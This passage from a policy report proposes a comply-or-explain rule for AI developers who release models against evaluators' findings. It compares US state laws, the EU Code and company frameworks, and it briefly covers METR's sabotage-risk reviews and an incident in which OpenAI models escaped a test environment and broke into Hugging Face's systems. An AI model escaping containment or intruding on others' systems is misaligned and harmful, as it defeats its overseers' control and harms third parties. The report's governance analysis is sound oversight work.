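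Coroners and the NTSB also usually report after people have died, which makes the danger hard to deny. The January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, which killed 67 people, shows how much difference that can make. The NTSB says it had warned for years about relying on pilots to see and avoid one another. After the crash it issued urgent recommendations on the airport's airspace, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once. Progress has been slower on the 50 recommendations in its final report of January 2026. Six months after that report, the NTSB's chair publicly complained that serious safety gaps remained (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

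A threshold finding comes before any harm, like the nuclear safety board's warning about tritium. In that case too, the accident was hypothetical, the dispute was technical, and the recipient ran the facility and had a schedule to keep. The board is therefore the closest of the four precedents, and it has the clearest record of refusals. Its ordinary procedure lets the plant keep operating while the Secretary considers the answer, just as aircraft keep flying while the FAA prepares its reply. Shutting down a working plant or an airline is expensive and can create new dangers, whereas a developer can delay the release of a new model.

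## What AI developers must explain today and how they have answered evaluators

The US Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject the nuclear safety board's recommendations. But neither of the main AI laws in force in December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, requires a developer to publish a reply when an outside evaluator reaches an adverse conclusion about its model. Nor do the laws that New York and Illinois have passed, which start to apply in 2027.

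### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier (most advanced) AI models. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

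A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if it publishes a good reason for doing so. But the developer writes the framework, so this rule is not necessarily stricter than comply or explain. If the framework lets the developer's own safety committee decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the committee can reject an evaluator's finding without breaking any rule. In the biological-weapons example, the developer would argue that it owed no extra safeguards because it had judged that Model A never crossed the threshold.

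The developer can also change the framework, but it must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This resembles a comply-or-explain duty, but the justification concerns the general rule, not the model that prompted the change, and it may come after the release. If the developer weakened its framework on 15 March and released Model A the next day, it could arguably wait until 14 April to justify the change.

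A developer's legally binding framework may differ from the one best known to the public. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so a departure from the policy does not necessarily breach California law.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer could probably meet the last requirement by writing "An outside evaluator tested Model A for three weeks", even if the evaluator concluded that the model was dangerous. It might have to summarise that conclusion as one of the results, but only if the evaluator's work was part of an assessment under the developer's framework.

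The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful. A developer could violate it by writing that outside experts had tested Model A and that the risk was low, while leaving out that the experts disagreed with that conclusion. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the developer's scientists may sincerely believe the evaluator is wrong.

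Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalties, and they are small. In the earlier hypothetical example, delaying Model A costs the developer $100 million, a hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation, so even a developer certain of being caught might choose the penalty over the delay.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a serious danger. The state exempts their reports from its public records law, so a suppressed finding could reach officials without the public learning of it.

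### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. In the text the New York State Senate published, the duty to report on outside evaluators is worded as it is in California's law, so it has the same gap.

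Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315 before it passed, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

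If the developer has materially deviated from the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, the auditor's report must explain the deviation and its rationale. Unlike in Britain, an outsider will write the explanation. The auditor has less reason than the developer to present the decision favorably, but may have to rely on the developer to learn its reasons. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The auditor can also recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to say whether it will make them.

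The audit would miss much of the dispute over Model A, because it tests whether a developer kept to its procedures. If the developer's framework allowed a committee to overrule the evaluator, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer followed it. An annual audit may also come many months after a release. Illinois has the same penalties as New York, and according to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them.

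### Europe's version of comply or explain

The EU AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign.

A company that has not signed the Code must show that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means". Under the European Commission's guidelines, it is expected to explain how, for instance by comparing its measures one by one with those in the Code. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Commission's AI Office will know less about what the company is doing.

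This is much closer to the UK Code than anything in the American laws, with two differences. First, the company must demonstrate compliance to a regulator that can reject its case, so its reasons have to be good. Second, the reasons go to the regulator, so Meta can depart from the whole Code without the public seeing why. The warning about extra requests may push companies to conform, as Marco Becht said of corporate codes.

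Signatories to the Code should have qualified independent evaluators test each new model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, and enough computing power and documentation to test the model.

Signatories to the Code must also tell the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, what conditions would undermine that judgement, and whether outsiders' input affected the decision to go ahead. They also give the Office the external evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. A developer that released Model A in Europe would therefore have to justify the release to an official who could read the finding. But it would only have to publish a summary, and only where that was necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

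| Law | Status in December 2026 | Role for outsiders | What the developer must publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None required | Summaries of risk assessments, and how far evaluators were involved | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | None required | The same as California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | The same, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
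| EU AI Act and Code | In force, with fines possible from August 2026 | Independent testing of most new models, for signatories | A summary, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European penalty is likely to matter to a large developer. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

### The White House accord

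On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

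The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) sums up its terms the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before its auditor had reached any conclusions.

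The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditor identifies. Read literally, this doesn't allow a company to explain why it won't fix a problem, which would make the accord stricter than comply or explain. In practice, the auditor's findings go to the board, and no outsider can check what the board did with them. The auditor also assesses whether controls work, which is a different question from whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company with excellent monitoring could still be wrong about Model A.

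### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Anthropic makes the most detailed commitments on outside review. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced regular risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. In some circumstances, Anthropic must have outside experts review a report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

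In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has separate rules on how reviewers are selected, their timing and access, and what a review should contain.

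In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the Trust had not used its new power when Anthropic published its August risk report. He thought it should do so next time at the latest. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, values the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also defends the new policy, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. The FRC makes a similar case for declaring departures from the UK Code.

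OpenAI commits to less. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testing is available. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for their opinion, which it considers along with other evidence. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leaves the decision to the company. If a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

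Neither of those versions specifies what the company will do if an evaluator disagrees with it. This matters a good deal under SB 53, because a developer can violate its framework only by breaking a commitment the framework contains.

### OpenAI and the gpt-oss reviewers

OpenAI gave the best public example of a developer answering reviewers point by point in August 2025, when it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights to remove its safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. It asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method.

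The reviewers made 22 recommendations. According to the model card, the technical document that accompanied the release, OpenAI acted on 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent and on 2 of the other 10. For example, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures and built a new test of that skill. The model card lists the three most urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined, with a reason for each.

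One recommendation was to give the model several attempts at every important test and count the best. If a model succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single attempt can therefore badly understate what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly, provided he can tell which attempt worked. OpenAI replied that it had run some experiments of this kind and expected little more from repeating all the tests. That may be right, but readers would need to see the results to judge.

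The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to compare gpt-oss only with versions of other models that don't refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI answered that the other models had hardly ever refused in earlier experiments, so new tests would change little. This is a good kind of answer because another researcher could test it by repeating the experiments.

The third refusal concerned ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures. The reviewers wanted it removed because some questions might still have inaccurate answers, and because OpenAI's changes made its scores hard to compare with other people's. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it still gave useful information after quality checks. Wrong official answers can hide a dangerous ability. If a tenth of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 90 per cent, and a less capable one can score nearly as high.

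METR later published its own summary of the review, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's. But the reviewers had commented on a method and had not found that gpt-oss crossed a threshold. Accepting half of their recommendations required some extra work from OpenAI and perhaps a short delay, a much smaller burden than holding back the models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews have become more critical. In the first report, *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR broadly agreed with the conclusion.

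In March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic had given METR the full report and a draft of an internal team's critique, and had answered more than two dozen questions. After METR had reviewed the 11 February version, Anthropic sent a revised one on 3 March. METR published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences.

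The most critical review came in May and covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models taking over research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim.

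Here too METR reviewed the report twice, first in the version it originally received and then taking account of planned changes. It still found the support inadequate in the second review. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make those changes in the public report, and promised a further review if the final text affected its opinions.

Rewriting the report may strengthen an argument that a critic finds weak, but it is a poor way to explain a disagreement. Readers have to compare two versions of a long document to see which criticisms the company accepted, and they may never learn why it rejected the others. METR reduced this problem by keeping both reviews public, and METR (2026) recommends reading the original review.

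METR's conclusion was about the argument, which is different from finding that a model is dangerous, because a safe model can have a badly argued safety report. People who think the developer should have to prove its model safe would still treat the two findings alike, since the developer hasn't done so in either case. Those who think the evaluator should have to prove danger would let the release go ahead while the developer improved its report.

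### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against deception or sabotage by the model itself, which OpenAI had not put in place.

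OpenAI denied any breach. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that these safeguards were needed only when a model combined "High" cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. Indirect tests and its own experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Critics replied that they saw no ambiguity in the wording.

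The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published documents with each other, much as the FRC finds undeclared departures by reading annual reports. It is not an evaluator and hadn't tested the model. OpenAI's answer resembles the literal reading of Provision 19, because under both there was no departure. Whoever is right, a developer that writes an ambiguous threshold will usually interpret it in its own favour, and under SB 53 only the Attorney General can take the question to court.

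The table marks OpenAI's reply and one of its gpt-oss answers against the FRC's five criteria.

| Criterion | Keeping ProtocolQA in the gpt-oss tests | Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Context and background | Meets it. The recommendation and the decision appear together. | Meets it. OpenAI identified the disputed rule and gave its reading. |
| Convincing rationale | Partly meets it. OpenAI describes its quality checks but not how many errors may remain. | Partly meets it. The case depends on a contested reading and on indirect tests of autonomy. |
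| Risks and mitigating actions | Fails. It doesn't discuss how wrong answers could hide a dangerous ability. | Mostly fails. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by people, but its reply doesn't cover what would follow if the autonomy tests were wrong. |
| Whether and when it will comply | Partly meets it. OpenAI may replace the test when better ones exist, but gives no date. | Missing, because OpenAI denies that it departed. |
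| Clear, persuasive wording | Clear and short. | Clear only to someone who has the framework at hand. |

Both answers are better than the three British explanations that the FRC called vague, since each gives a reason that critics can dispute. Both are weak on the third criterion, because OpenAI explained its reasoning but said little about what would happen if it was wrong.

### Who decides what the public sees

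These exchanges are public because the developers allowed it, or because the critic worked only from public documents. An evaluator that tests an unreleased model usually signs a confidentiality agreement, and its terms determine what others will learn. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. There is no sign that OpenAI used the right to remove a criticism, but readers of the report could not have known if it had.

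METR obtained better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk of AI agents acting against the companies' wishes. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but according to METR they had no editorial control and so could not change its conclusions.

A reader may still worry that the missing facts would have changed the picture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals with this in a single sentence near the top, stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) went further and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four points:

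- what kind of material the company had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing material was important

An evaluator's published opinion of the redactions is a practical answer to the secrecy problem in the Model A case, because it tells readers, who can't judge the redactions themselves, what someone who saw the full text thought of them. This works only if the developer lets the evaluator see everything and publish its opinion. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois require the developer to describe and justify its redactions but don't require anyone else to agree with them.

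Researchers without an agreement can publish what they like, but they see much less. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems they could find with access to its inner workings and training records. The same year Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned that developers' terms of service could expose independent testers to suspended accounts or legal threats, and asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Outsiders therefore tend to need the developer's consent to have both the evidence for well-founded criticism and the freedom to publish it.

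### Reviews under unpublished criteria

The US government also reviews advanced models before release, under an unpublished, voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to release it, according to headlines collected by Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. She also reported critics' fears that the government was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

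On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) supports the aim of reviewing models but objects to a confidential process. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a detailed list of what the government tests for could help someone train a model to pass, or show an attacker where to look. Those reasons are much weaker for the thresholds and for the rule on what happens when a model crosses one, which several developers have published for years without obvious harm.

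Without the criteria, nobody outside the process can identify a departure. Anyone can check whether Archie Norman has been on the board of Marks & Spencer for more than nine years. But when a developer releases a model after a federal review, the public can't tell whether the model passed, the company persuaded officials to drop an objection, or the company went ahead despite one. If a release is late, the public can't tell whether the government found a danger or the company wasn't ready.

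## Drafting a comply-or-explain rule for threshold findings

A rule for threshold findings has to settle nine matters, starting with which findings it lets a developer depart from. A weak early choice can undermine later ones. For example, a long waiting period achieves little if the developer picked a lenient evaluator that never issues an adverse finding.

### Which findings allow departure

A drafter could let developers depart from every finding, from none, or from all except those on certain thresholds. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar range of responses for a company that reviewers find has broken its own framework. The company could carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas.

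They suggest the middle option for more ambitious companies. In their version, however, the company chooses the key areas and may act only on the findings it agrees with, which would return the disputed decision to the developer. The law or the regulator should therefore list the closed thresholds in advance.

The best test for which findings developers must follow, with no option to explain a departure, is whether a mistake would do irreversible harm to outsiders. Under this test, developers would have to comply with findings on biological-weapons thresholds and could not publish a model's weights after an adverse finding. They could still explain a departure from a finding about a modest hacking ability if the model runs only on their own servers, where they can cut off access.

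For a closed threshold, the developer could still appeal to a second evaluator or use a different safeguard that the evaluator accepts as equally good. No developer should be able to depart from the duty to have its model evaluated.

### Who appoints and pays the evaluator

At present, developers usually arrange their own external assessments. Under the White House accord, the companies themselves will "hire an external auditor", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, also describes developers deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them.

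Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers who want to keep a large client may be too generous, especially if they work for small firms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would ban fees that depend on the result, but doubt this is enough, since an evaluator may still hope for repeat business. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An evaluator whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17 per cent from each.

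A common fund would remove the direct financial link between developer and evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money and that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund. Because the Forum is the developers' industry body, it should not choose who receives the money.

A government evaluator may face political pressure, even though it has no client to lose. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

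The safest arrangement is probably for a regulator to assign evaluators from an accredited panel and pay them from a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a multi-month audit based on direct evidence costs $1 million or more. At $1 million per audit, six developers that each make three major releases a year would pay about $18 million a year, much less than the $100 million cost of one wrongful delay in the earlier example.

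### Who publishes the finding, and when

A developer that publishes the finding itself can bury or soften it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators published a detailed report, but the terms of the investigation let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

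Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. Such clauses may persuade developers to volunteer for assessment, but they are unnecessary under a compulsory rule. The evaluator should publish the finding and control its wording, and the developer should be allowed to remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information.

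Publishing a finding immediately would spread any factual errors, and publishing it after the model's release would be too late to influence the decision. A workable compromise is for the evaluator to notify the regulator on day 0, give the developer until day 5 to correct facts, and publish on day 10. The evaluator should publish on that date even if the developer is still undecided, because otherwise the developer could delay publication by delaying its decision. The evaluator should also record every correction the developer requests, so that a checker can see whether the developer used factual corrections to press for a different conclusion.

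### What the explanation must contain

A drafter could let the developer decide what an explanation contains, as the FRC largely does, or make each item compulsory. A compulsory list is safer. It should cover every point in the strong explanation for Model A and the additions to it, including the evaluator's own words, the evidence on both sides and the kinds of material withheld. The developer should also have to name who is responsible for the substitute safeguards and specify the model version, safety settings and form of access that the explanation covers.

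Brundage and colleagues would tie audit certificates to a particular version and settings in the same way. Without that limit, a developer could justify releasing a closely monitored chatbot and then reuse the explanation to sell the model to businesses with the filters turned off.

### How long the developer must wait

A fixed waiting period gives the public time to read the developer's explanation before the model is on sale. It also avoids giving the evaluator a veto, which the evaluator would have if the developer had to wait until the evaluator was satisfied. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a recent precedent, a voluntary 30-day window for government review that gives officials no power to block a release.

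A 14-day wait after the explanation would make day 24 the earliest release date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so 24 days is roughly a fifth of a release cycle. If the wait costs the developer $20 million and an unsafe release would cause $200 million in expected harm, the wait is worthwhile when it has at least a one in ten chance of stopping the release or making it safe.

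The rule must also specify which actions have to wait. Homewood and colleagues list internal use, public release, publication of weights, further training and new capabilities as actions a company might delay. Internal use belongs on the list because the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Developers and evaluators still have to run a model to test it, so the rule should permit isolated testing and work on safeguards but not everyday use by staff.

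### Whether the evaluator may reply in public

The evaluator should reply publicly within seven days, because a private reply would leave the public with only the developer's account of the dispute. The reply should address only whether the developer's explanation describes the finding fairly, whether the developer's evidence changes the evaluator's view, and whether the redactions hide anything important.

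A confidentiality agreement could make this right worthless. The rule should therefore override any contract term that bars a reply, and protect evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing and reporting. Charnock and colleagues suggest including similar legal protection in the evaluation agreement.

### Who checks truth and completeness

The evaluator that made the finding knows the evidence best, but it is a party to the dispute. Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews and poorly for AI expertise, and give AI evaluation firms the opposite ratings. A regulator could pair an accounting firm with a second evaluator that had no part in the finding.

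The developer's internal auditors could also examine release gates (the approvals a model needs before launch) and the controls on who can override a refusal, as Gomez and colleagues propose. These procedures change more slowly than models, so a check on them stays useful for longer. But internal auditors work for the developer, so they shouldn't have the final say.

Checkers can read secret evidence in a clean room, which is a secure room or isolated computer system from which they can't remove material. Companies already use clean rooms to share sensitive information before mergers. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and that disagreements go to arbitration. In the Model A case, a checker who is refused access to the records of the novice trial should give the trial no weight.

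Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and set the second as their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors should detect cherry-picked results and confirm that the model they examined is the one on sale, but they could still miss sophisticated fraud.

### When a departure expires

A departure could last until the developer chooses to end it, until a fixed date, or until there is a material change. The first option lets a temporary exception become permanent. The other two work best together, with the departure ending after 90 days or on a material change, whichever comes first.

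Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI model. The rule should therefore give examples, such as new tools, more computing power for each answer, weaker monitoring or access for a new group of users. To renew a departure, the developer should have to publish a new explanation with new evidence and wait again. If it doesn't renew in time, it must add the missing safeguards or withdraw the model.

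### What happens if the evaluator is late

OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release the model anyway, which rewards understaffing. But under an indefinite hold, a slow evaluator could block a safe model for months. Delays are likely, since few organisations can do this work and it is hard to predict how long it will take. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site at OpenAI and needed six days.

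One solution is a single 14-day extension, after which the developer may release the model, but only with the safeguards its framework prescribes for a model over the threshold. A late evaluation would require the developer to add some filters and user checks, but would not block the launch. The clock should stop whenever the developer is late in providing access. Evaluators can also save time by testing earlier versions while training continues. Charnock and colleagues note that this need not delay a release.

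If the evaluator misses only the deadline for its public reply, the waiting period should still end on day 24.

### Model A under the rule

The test suggested above would close the biological-weapons threshold to departures, so Model A's developer would have to add the safeguards, agree on an equivalent with the evaluator or win its appeal. The timetable below shows what would happen if lawmakers left that threshold open.

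| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 March | The evaluator delivers its finding and notifies the regulator. Staff stop using Model A except for testing and safety work. |
| 5 | 7 March | The period for factual corrections ends. The evaluator fixes a wrong version number and keeps its conclusion. |
| 10 | 12 March | The developer publishes its notice of departure and explanation, and the evaluator publishes the finding. |
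| 17 | 19 March | The evaluator replies that a 40-person trial can't rule out a large effect. |
| 24 | 26 March | The checker has published its results, and the developer may release the model. |
| 114 | 24 June | The departure expires, 90 days after release. |

The developer had planned to release the model on 16 March, so the rule delays the release by ten days. The developer has the evaluator's reply for the last seven of those days. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common flaws in safety arguments includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and the developer's use of its small trial is a good example.

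The developer's board should have to consider the reply before the release. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to government. The board could still approve the release, but it couldn't later claim that it hadn't been told about the weakness in the trial.

The departure expires on 24 June, but the developer promised results from its 200-person trial by 30 June. Unless it finishes the trial sooner, it will have no new evidence to support a renewal and must add the safeguards by 24 June or withdraw the model.

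### The same case with a rival's launch on day 12

Suppose a rival launches a similar model on 14 March, two days after the developer publishes its explanation, and the developer's sales staff want to release Model A on 16 March as originally planned. If each day of delay now costs $5 million, releasing ten days early is worth $50 million.

The finding and the explanation are already public, so launching early would defeat only the waiting period. A fine of $1 million, or even $1 million for each of the ten days, would be cheaper than waiting. The penalty has to exceed $50 million, as the EU's maximum would for a large developer. The regulator should also be able to ask a court to suspend access until day 24.

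The developer might rewrite its explanation to say that holding back Model A is pointless now that a similar model is available. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies already define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. The argument could be true, but the rival's model may have better safeguards or lack the dangerous ability, so the developer should have to support the comparison with test evidence. A new reason should also restart the 14-day wait. If the developer added this one on day 12, the earliest release would move to day 26 (28 March).

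A rushed launch could also strain the substitute safeguards by bringing more flagged conversations than the biologists can review within 24 hours. The rule can't prevent that, but sampling the review times would reveal it.

A rival's launch on day 3 would be harder to deal with, because the public wouldn't yet know about the finding. If the developer released Model A the next day, only the regulator's register entry would show that it had departed from the finding. If a release comes early, the regulator should therefore publish the entry at once.

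### How the rule could fail

A developer could follow the timetable and still defeat the purpose of the rule. The table lists five ways this could happen, with a sign and a possible remedy for each.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rewrites a threshold so that no finding arises | The definition changes shortly before or during an evaluation | Apply the version in force when the evaluation began |
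| Developers get lenient evaluators | One evaluator reports far fewer crossings than others do on similar models | Have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of tests |
| The developer reuses wording between models | The explanation still reads as true after a change of model name | Require test results specific to each model |
| Departures never expire | Renewals cite no new evidence | Make the safeguards compulsory if a renewal fails |
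| Internal use begins before the explanation appears | Usage logs show staff or AI agents using the model for ordinary work during the wait | Give the checker access to the logs |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 in ways that some observers thought weakened it, and that no outside body could demand a justification. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, including better evidence about the danger. But if the change would cancel a finding about a model that an evaluator is already testing, the developer should have to treat the change as a departure and explain it.

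Lenient evaluators are hard to detect from their results alone. In the earlier error-rate example, a competent evaluator flags 14 models out of 100. It still has about a 22 per cent chance of flagging none of its first ten, so ten clean results in a row are only weak evidence of leniency. The chance falls to about 5 per cent after 20 models, but one evaluator could take years to assess that many. Repeat tests would show sooner whether an evaluator is lenient, and the Frontier Model Forum considers them most useful for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

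Premature internal use is the hardest of the five to detect, since outsiders can't see when staff start using a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators continuous access to developers' internal systems, comparable to what the developer's own risk staff have. An evaluator with that access could compare the date of first use with the date of the explanation.

### Whether a right to explain makes departure look legitimate

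The rule would let a developer that releases a model against an evaluator's warning say that it gave notice, published its reasons, waited 14 days and passed an official check, whereas without the rule it would simply have ignored the warning. Customers may take that as approval. If someone later sues, the developer can cite the same steps as evidence that it took reasonable care. Other developers may come to see an adverse finding as a requirement to file paperwork and wait a known number of days. This is a serious objection because the FRC has tried to make departures from the British code respectable, and it would be dangerous to make departures from biological-weapons findings respectable too.

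Without a rule, developers can still depart from a finding, and the public may never find out. An evaluator bound by confidentiality can't announce that a company ignored its finding. British companies concealed departures even though they had a duty to declare them, and most AI developers have no comparable duty. A published departure at least gives governments, journalists and courts something to act on.

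The reply is convincing where the realistic alternative is no rule. It is much weaker where lawmakers could make the finding binding, because the right to explain would permit a release that the law could have stopped. This is another reason not to let developers explain instead of complying at the most serious thresholds.

The drafter can also make the procedure look less like approval of the release. The rule should state that following the procedure is no defence to a claim for harm, and that the checker has not judged whether the release is safe. Wherever the developer offers the model, it should also have to tell customers that it released the model despite an evaluator's finding, and link to the finding and the evaluator's reply.
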